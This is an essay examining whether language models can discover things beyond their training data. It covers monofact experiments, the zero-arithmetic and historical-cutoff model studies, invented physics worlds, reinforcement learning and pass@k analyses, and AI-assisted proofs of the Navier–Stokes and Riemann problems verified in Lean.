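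Training sets with more monofacts usually cover more combinations of elements, so Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether this variety explained the rise in discovery. They built sets with exactly 5,000 combinations in 10,000 examples and varied only how many combinations occurred once. Discovery still rose with the monofact rate. More reasoning at the time of answering raised discovery overall but did not remove the trend.

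The size of the effect calls for some caution, because gpt-oss-20b already found 21.3% of the formulas with no monofacts, about three quarters of its best result. The monofact rate covers only the extra training, and the models had presumably learned a good deal of chemistry before that. The experiments therefore support the predicted direction of the effect much better than they support the bounds.

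### Where the effect disappears

When gpt-oss-20b was trained on the second set of materials examples three or five times instead of once, discovery no longer rose with the monofact rate. Repetition increased discovery when there were few monofacts and reduced it when there were many. It also raised the calibration error, especially at high monofact rates. This fits the lower bound, which subtracts calibration error from the monofact rate. The model may have begun to memorise the rare examples instead of learning from them.

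The effect also did not carry over to a new field on its own. Models trained only on the DNA task did much worse at finding materials, and the monofact rate of their DNA data made no clear difference. A model trained on a mix of DNA and materials examples, both with monofact rates of 100%, slightly outperformed one trained on materials alone. So rare examples from one science may help in another, but only alongside data from the second.

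The trade-off between discoveries and falsehoods also changed under distribution shift. On unseen materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and falsehoods rose together, as the theory predicts. The 2025 materials differed much more from the training set in the elements they contained. On these, 98% to 99% of the model's output was already unseen at every monofact rate, so more monofacts could hardly increase that share, and falsehoods fell as discoveries rose. The theorems do not predict this result, because they apply to the distribution that produced the training data.

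In all these results, an output counts as a discovery only if it exactly matches the recorded answer. A different material with the requested properties would count as a failure, even if it were more useful, so the test can miss real discoveries. It can also overcount them, because a formula that is new to the database may already be known to science. A pass@16 of 27.8% means that the right formula was among the model's 16 attempts for 27.8% of the problems. A chemist who did not already have the answer would still have to work out which attempt was right.

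## What happens when a concept is left out of the training data?

Uzunoglu and colleagues could count a formula as a discovery because it entered the database only after their models' training data ended. Most tests of language models lack this safeguard. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 physics problems right. It might have worked out all 80, or it might have read the solutions to 60 of the 100 during training and worked out half of the other 40. Researchers call the presence of test material in the training data *contamination*, and it makes a model look more capable than it is.

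Deleting copied questions reduces contamination but doesn't remove it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that a modern corpus already contains the theories, explanations and arguments from scientific reasoning, so a model can recombine them without repeating the inference behind them. For example, a developer could delete every page that mentions general relativity, but many of the remaining pages on black holes and satellite navigation would still depend on the theory.

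A cleaner test requires control over all of the model's training data. Researchers can build a small training set that omits one concept, or train a model only on books printed before anyone had the concept. They cannot do either with a finished commercial model, but they can still test it on a world they have invented.

### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues left the number zero out of the training data. They generated sums and differences of two to four single digits, such as 4+9−8+8=13. Any problem with a 0 to the left of the equals sign, or with 0 as its answer, could appear only in the test. The models trained on 10,000 of the other problems. The character 0 still appeared in training at the end of answers such as 10, and made up about 2.5% of the tokens the models learned to predict.

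The training problems contain clues about zero. The last digits of the answers 12, 11 and 10 suggest that 0 comes one below 1. The problems 4−3=1 and 2−3=−1 also leave a gap where the answer to 3−3 should be. But every test problem is outside the support of the training distribution.

Some psychologists think that language helps children learn numbers, so the researchers also tested whether it helps a network. They took web text, turned most numerals into words, and discarded documents that still contained mathematical symbols. They then pretrained a model the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the remaining text, which could still mention "nothing" or "three apples" but had almost no written arithmetic. They compared this model with an identical network without pretraining, another pretrained on unfiltered text, and a much smaller network.

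None of the models generalised to problems with zero. Accuracy on new problems without zero levelled off as training went on, while accuracy on problems with zero showed no sign of improving.

In one run, when the right answer was 0, 59% of the wrong answers were −1 and 12% were 1. When 0 was one of the digits to be added or subtracted, 41% of the wrong answers were consistent with reading it as 4 (for example, answering 12 to 2+6+0), and 35% with reading it as 5. These errors suggest that the model guessed a value for 0 near 5, the average of the digits from 1 to 9. That is a sensible guess for a digit of unknown value, but it ignores the clues to what the value is.

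The models improved once the training set included some problems with zero. The model pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the test problems right with 64 of these examples, and more than 90% with 1,024. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than the network without pretraining to reach the same accuracy (95% confidence interval 41% to 56%). Language therefore helped the model learn about zero from examples, but didn't remove the need for them. Even 64 is a lot, since a single example such as 2+6+0=8 is enough in principle to determine the value of 0.

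### Is zero special?

To test whether zero was unusually hard, Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment, leaving out each of the other digits in turn. The models did best when the missing digit was 4, 5 or 6 and worst when it was 0, 1 or 9. In base 8, where the digits run from 0 to 7, the hardest were 0, 1 and 7.

One explanation is that the models were interpolating. A missing 5 has neighbours on both sides, and the model's internal representation of it was similar to those of several other digits, while those of 0 and 9 were similar to fewer. Nine is also harder because adding 1 to it starts a carry.

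Zeng and colleagues conclude that zero is a special case, but I think this control weakens that conclusion. Nine was also among the hardest digits, even though it requires no new idea, so zero may be hard partly because it is at the end of the range.

It's also unclear whether failure here shows a limit specific to machines, since people took a long time to arrive at zero too. By Zeng and colleagues' dates, about 2,400 years passed between the Babylonians' first use of a mark for an empty place in a number and 628, when the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number.

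The results leave the effect of model size open. The researchers also tested two models with a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, and both failed. But zero had appeared many times in these models' pretraining data, so the researchers replaced all the digits and signs with new symbols whose meaning the models had to learn. The models therefore failed to connect a familiar concept to an unfamiliar symbol, which is a different problem from lacking the concept. Every model also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The experiment falls far short of proving the philosopher Jerry Fodor's claim that no learner can acquire a more powerful concept than those it already has.

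### A model that stops in 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They chose that date because older works are out of copyright in the United States. If the dates are right, the text contains nothing about digital computers or the Second World War.

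They first measured how well the model, called talkie, anticipates later history. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and calculated how surprising each one was:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

A 100-byte description has a probability of 2^(−100) at 1 bit per byte, but 2^(−120) at 1.2 bits per byte, which is about a million times lower. Average surprise rose after the cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

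*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in surprise for several historical models, including the paper's own TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff. For the modern model Llama 3.1, surprise stayed roughly flat across the centuries. This is good evidence that the cutoffs work, but weaker evidence about foresight, because talkie would assign high surprise to a sentence about a computer virus for its words alone, even if it could have predicted the event.

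A programming test measures more directly what talkie can do with an idea missing from its data. Levine and colleagues showed historical models a few short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The historical models did far worse than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

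In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by copying that code and changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It may, and books from before 1931 discuss both ciphers and subtraction at length. But with 100 attempts at each problem, small random changes to copied code will sometimes work by luck.

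### Is the missing knowledge to blame?

When talkie fails at something, its cutoff may not be the reason. To separate the causes, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The twin did better on average on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

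Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes partly from the subjects that old texts cover and partly from the many mistakes software makes when it transcribes scanned pages. In a controlled experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to about 70%.

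The style of a question can also affect a model's accuracy. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite multiple-choice questions about everyday activities, such as cooking and fishing, in old-fashioned English. The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. The activities were familiar to both models, so a change of wording alone can look like a difference in reasoning ability.

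Even on questions about its own period, talkie does far worse than the best modern models. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the instruction-tuned version of talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Modern models are trained on far more text, including what later historians wrote. But the base version of talkie scored best when the test measured how much probability each model assigned to authentic historical answers, because modern models often assign more probability to answers that sound modern.

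### How later facts leak in

Historical models have contamination problems of their own, which researchers call *temporal leakage*. An earlier, 7-billion-parameter version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as US president in 1936 and listed laws from his New Deal. The 13-billion-parameter model could also give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, one about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and one about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list every volume under the year the journal began, so a volume from the 1960s can pass a filter for text from before 1914. Old books can also contain modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems sometimes inserted modern facts into the text they were transcribing.

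Post-training can also introduce modern material. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to answer questions using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias instead of modern chat transcripts. But they then used a modern model, Claude, to judge its answers, and after this stage the earlier version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. Luo and colleagues used stricter training examples, in which every answer could use only words from a passage printed before 1914, plus some basic words such as "the".

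Luo and colleagues measured leakage by asking several models to identify 1,744 historical events from descriptions. The table shows the share of events for which each model added correct information that wasn't in the description. GPT-1900 is a 3.3-billion-parameter model made by Michael Hla, an independent researcher.

| Instruction-tuned model | Training text ends | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
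|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The last column probably understates the leakage. TypewriterLM could recall only about a fifth of the events before its cutoff, though its training data presumably mention most of them. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, 0.6% recalled means about 3% leaked in. For talkie, the same calculation gives 1.7%. These estimates are crude, since a lucky guess would count as recall and a leaked event may appear only once in the data. Still, a weak model can seem to have less leakage than it does because it recalls so little.

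### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a far harder test. Developers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

Hla tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis, trained on text from before 1900. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, he gave the model descriptions of experiments that the physics of the time could not explain. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, an important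 step towards general relativity. The model mostly failed, producing plausible-sounding imitations of old physics writing.

Hla's related models include *GPT-1905*, which also has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, with a cutoff just before Einstein's paper on special relativity. For *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to train GPT-1900 to explain why 19th-century physics fails on such experiments, and the model scored 0.58 on the project's physics test.

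Even a good answer from these models would need careful checking. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a version Hla built to be cleaner, says the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some post-1900 text. Luo and colleagues also note that its instruction tuning used answers written freely by a modern language model. An apparent insight about photons might have come from either source.

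We can learn even less from the failures, because the model is so weak. The base version of GPT-1900 got 23.9% right on a set of harder school science questions, about what guessing would give, since most had four options. It got 36.7% on an easier set. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models are structurally incapable of the step Einstein made from experience to new axioms, but a model this weak would fail whether or not that is true.

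A proper test needs a much larger model, which Levine and colleagues are working towards. They planned to release a successor at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and they estimate that their collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT. The test would also need text in more languages, because Einstein published his first version of the lift argument in German in 1907 and talkie trained mainly on English. Historical models exist in other languages, such as *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for classical Chinese, but its 1840 cutoff is too early to help with relativity.

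A complete corpus from 1911 would include Einstein's 1907 paper, in which he took the first steps toward his theory. A model that succeeded would have finished the theory, not started it, though that would still be an extraordinary result.

### Physics in invented worlds

Researchers can use an invented world to test the strongest models without retraining them. Zhang (2026) tried this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

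In the simplest world, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces F = ma. A steady push gives a steady speed, and an object stops the moment the push ends. The models received 12 observations in everyday language instead of the equation. One was that a block moves at full pace the instant a steady pull begins. The models also had to avoid a list of words that included "velocity", "mass" and "friction".

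In each trial, the model went through four stages. It proposed rules to explain all the observations, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, used them to make numerical predictions about new situations, and looked for mistakes in its own work. Each stage ran in a new session that received only the final text of earlier stages. To pass, a model had to get the first three stages right, and its rules had to be well organised, without needless repetition. Zhang fixed these criteria in advance. Two AI models judged the answers, and a person settled their disagreements if there were too many.

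Each model made five attempts. The table shows how many passed each part of the test.

| F = mv world | Found the rules | Rewrote them correctly | Predicted correctly | Organised them well | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total out of 15 | 11 | 10 | 14 | 11 | 6 |

The overall score of 6 out of 15 doesn't reflect how much the models got right. GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time, and failed three trials only because its rules were repetitive or poorly connected. Gemini did have trouble with the physics. According to Zhang, it reintroduced F = ma in four of its five attempts, although its numerical predictions still passed in three of those four. The score would be easier to interpret alongside results from physicists who took the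 same test with the same list of forbidden words.

The second world followed Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and earth and fire each move towards their natural place. The models again passed 6 of 15 trials. Their training data certainly included this theory, nearly always described as wrong. The F = mv world isn't entirely new either, because modern textbooks often summarise Aristotle's view of motion similarly.

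The third, Decay World, is harder to find described in books. Every directly measurable quantity in motion, heat, rotation or orbits loses 1% of its value each second, without friction or any other ordinary cause. The models passed none of the 15 trials, even though Zhang did not require well-organised rules here. They almost always predicted correctly whether a quantity would rise or fall, but often got the amount wrong because they reverted to the relations of ordinary physics.

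Suppose an object loses 1% of its speed each second. After 10 seconds, its speed is 0.99^10, or about 90%, of its starting value. A model might instead apply the 1% loss to kinetic energy, as ordinary physics would suggest. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, the model would predict that the speed falls only to about 95%. It would correctly predict that the object slows down but underestimate by how much.

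The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In each world, the model's review reported no errors in at least two-thirds of the trials that contained one. Zhang found that the AI judges' reliability also varied across the three worlds, a reminder that judges can face distribution shift too.

A model can fail to find a law even when all its data follow that law. 张 describes an experiment in which the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong, because nothing had forced it to use the same law for every system.

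### Small models, frontier models and examples in the prompt

In these tests, the models with well-controlled training data are small or badly informed, and the capable ones were trained on almost everything. The zero experiment is convincing about networks of GPT-2's size that answer immediately, but I wouldn't extend it to frontier models, which are far larger and can reason at length before they answer. Zhang's results are better evidence about frontier models. They show that these models could often work out an unfamiliar law, but that familiar physics hindered them when the law was strange enough. The results don't support a precise success rate, because each model had only five attempts in each world.

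*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends using both invented worlds and historical cutoffs to test discovery. It says that if AI systems passed these tests but still found no comparable new theories of the real world, part of the difficulty might lie in physics itself, because the remaining theories could be very complicated or impossible to test by experiment.

The tests also differ in where the new evidence enters. In the zero experiment, the 64 examples were part of the training data and changed the network's weights. The Python programs shown to talkie and the observations in Zhang's worlds were in the prompt, and the weights stayed the same. Learning from a prompt takes a model beyond its training data, but only when somebody supplies the evidence. A large model can need very little of it: GPT-5.5 found the rules of the F = mv world five times out of five from 12 observations.

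But Zhang knew the law and wrote the 12 observations to reveal it, just as Hla knew which thought experiment had led to general relativity. Choosing the evidence is a large part of a discovery. In 1911 a physicist had thousands of unexplained observations to choose from, and nobody could say which mattered.

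## Do search and checked answers take a system past its training data?

A physicist in 1911 could not have said which observations mattered, but could have tested a new theory of gravity once somebody proposed one. Where a good test exists, a system can propose many ideas, throw out those that fail and train on those that pass, without knowing in advance which are right.

### Learning chess without human games

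The classic example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). They gave AlphaZero the rules but no human games. For each position, a neural network estimates who will win and how promising each legal move is. A search then explores many continuations, concentrating on the promising ones, and chooses a move.

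The network starts with random weights, so the first games are close to random. But every game ends with a result the rules determine. Training adjusts the network to predict that result and to favour the moves the search rated highest. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games to train on. After nine hours of this on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The small transformers that learned chess by imitating weak players had stopped at a rating of about 1500.

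Search can also find a good move that would be unlikely in a human game. AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo, learned first from human games of Go and then by playing itself. In 2016, its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol startled the commentators. AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

Both programs surpassed human play through computation, without collecting evidence about the outside world. They could do this because the rules already determine which positions are won and so provide an exact check.

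### Counting attempts

Developers now train language models in a similar loop, called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics or programming problem. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the program on test cases. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely.

Does this give the model new abilities, or does it only make existing ones more reliable? Researchers usually answer by giving the original model many attempts and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem has an independent chance p of being right, the chance of at least one success is

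1 − (1 − p)^k

A system with a 1% chance of producing a given answer on each attempt will produce it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time, but only 2.5% of the time if the chance per attempt is 1 in 10,000.

Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is nearly 100%, because it will almost certainly solve both problems at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

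Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Many of these experiments use the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The chance that 256 random guesses include the right answer to a given problem is about 23%. Pass@k also provides no way to recognise the right attempt.

Whether a base model "can" solve a problem depends on the number of attempts allowed, k, and no value of k marks the true boundary of what the model can do. A language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts even an untrained one would write out any proof.

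### Existing solutions made likelier

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and one Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models were clearly ahead on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

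Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but had not taught them new kinds of reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test covered only two problems.

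Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's success. The researchers read its reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where an answer must pass every test.

By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. The extra solutions came from the stronger model.

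### Problems too hard to learn from

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, identify a reason why ordinary reinforcement learning may not reach harder problems. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times and gives each attempt an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

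Suppose one of eight attempts is right. The right attempt gets an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so training makes the right one more likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight fail about 92% of the time. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always equally strong, so even a beginner wins some games.

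To get past it, Cai and colleagues gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem. They then selected ten problems it rarely solved and ten just beyond its reach, trained it briefly on a teacher's worked solutions to those twenty, and resumed reinforcement learning. They repeated the cycle three times.

The experiments covered five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of the AIME and on MATH500, a broader set of 500 problems. The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before training, the five models had 538 cases in which a model failed to solve a problem in 256 attempts. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but it also made 38 previously solvable cases unsolvable.

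Individual results vary more than the averages suggest. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly above the 33.3% reached with the curriculum. Making 256 random guesses per problem would score higher than 12.2%, so the starting model had probably failed to finish or format many of its answers. Some of the apparent growth in ability may come from finishing and formatting more answers correctly.

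The curriculum result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion, because the teacher's solutions brought in outside information. But little of it may be needed, since at most 60 worked problems per model were enough to make many others solvable.

### A few decisions

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes the text a model writes by combining a base model, Qwen3-4B, with its trained version. At each step of writing, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. Where these differed, the combination used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, the base model wrote as usual.

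The base and trained models differed at about 4% of tokens. Using the trained model's tokens at only those positions raised the base model's pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model scored 19.3%, so this recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

The later choices were harder to imitate. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Sharpening the base model's probabilities, so that it chose its most probable solutions more often, didn't help on the AIME either. The trained model had evidently learned where each choice was appropriate.

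A separate run with more attempts gave these results:

| Model and method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, combination | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |
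| Qwen3-8B, combination | 27.2% | 51.7% | 58.3% | 72.5% |

The trained models lose their lead by k = 256, as Yue and colleagues found. But the combination solves more problems than the trained model, so the trained model's pass@256 understates the value of what training taught. Training also makes a model's answers less varied, which damages calibration, while the combination keeps more of the base model's variety. The combination's lead over the smaller base model at k = 256 could still be due to chance, and it has to run two models at every step.

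The combination's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the 4% described as "a few decisions" is about 250 choices per answer. Most of the changes the researchers examined were ordinary differences of wording, but each one alters the text that the base model continues from.

### Why length matters

When a solution needs many good choices, making each one more likely can amount to a new ability. Suppose a proof requires 20 correct decisions in a row, and a base model makes each one correctly half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the chance of getting each decision right to 95%, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already take every step, but getting the whole proof from it would have been impractical.

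Tests on competition problems with a few thousand tokens of reasoning may therefore understate what reinforcement learning can do. Cai and colleagues mention earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems that models could solve. The case that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond the base model's abilities is weak, although the small models in these experiments often stayed close to that limit.

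The mathematical results of 2026 required far longer chains of reasoning. They show what pretraining, reinforcement learning and search can produce together, but they can't settle this dispute, because the companies have not published enough about the models' training to separate the effects of the three.

### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure and friction. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a *singularity*, a point where some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. A singularity occurs in a simpler equation, where y starts at 1 and grows at a rate of y². The solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

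The Clay Mathematics Institute put the Navier–Stokes problem on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that a singularity can form, with a written account and a version in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof. They took 88 hours to reach it, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 more on the Lean version.

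People chose the target and when to start. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it launched the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Such a rumour is useful evidence even if it contains no mathematics, because it makes an expensive search look worthwhile.

How much other people contributed is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had made a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on or had access to their Codex sessions. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data but did not answer his further question about training. The public account does not establish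 that the sessions were in the training data. If they were, the proof would be a case of contamination and weaker evidence of independent discovery.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports.

### Hundreds of problems at once

OpenAI's release of 6 October is better evidence of breadth than a single famous proof, which might reflect unusual human attention to one problem. The release consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People therefore chose the problems and supplied the prompts, but usually did not steer the work through a long conversation.

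The system solved or made partial progress on about 9% of the problems. These were research questions, so 9% is a better result than it would be on an exam.

According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project, a group that promotes formal proof, noted in November that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. The rest depend on slower checks by human readers. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the Lean proofs in the release and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

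### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, in 1859. The function equals zero at infinitely many points in the complex plane. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from some "trivial" ones, lie on the line where the real part is ½.

This limits how irregular the primes can be. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that, if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than (√x ln x)/(8π) for all x above 2,657. There are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and under this bound the estimate is off by at most 1.1 million.

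An earlier attempt relied on people much less than the final proof did. In the summer of 2026, staff at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic reports that it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 subordinate agents to vet its approaches, while people did little more than encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way for any of those approaches to prove the full hypothesis.

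In October, an AI system proved the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which states that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function is at least a fixed distance from the edge of the strip where it could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that human experts had worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. The proof also covers the analogous hypothesis for the family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. His argument derives from one that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits the number of points of some kind by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree 1,000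 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a 50-fold zero at each point, there can be at most 1,000/50 = 20 points.

Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. In a note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a way to imitate one using a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. To study primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain about √X steps long.

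Alpöge proposed combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogous case. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Nobody has reported what Claude would have found without him, so this is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. The work also built on other recent results. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November.

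### What a proof checker guarantees

Alpöge released a Lean archive of about 17 million lines, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, rather than an ordinary paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

Lean is a precise language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms, whether a person, a language model or a random process wrote the proof. Nobody therefore has to trust the author or read all 17 million lines.

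But Lean could still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. An author might define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean something trivial, add the conclusion as an axiom, or leave a gap under the placeholder "sorry". The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore applied four tests:

- The formal statement must express the real hypothesis. This one was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and specialists had vetted it.
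- The code must compile. Dozens of people compiled it and reproduced the same raw proof.
- The theorem proved must be exactly the library's statement. Two independent tools confirmed the match.
- The proof must be valid. Lean's own kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked from an exported copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected them. The communities certified the result one day after the announcement.

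Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check. All 175,187 files compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations those theorems need and found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and six kernels accepted it.

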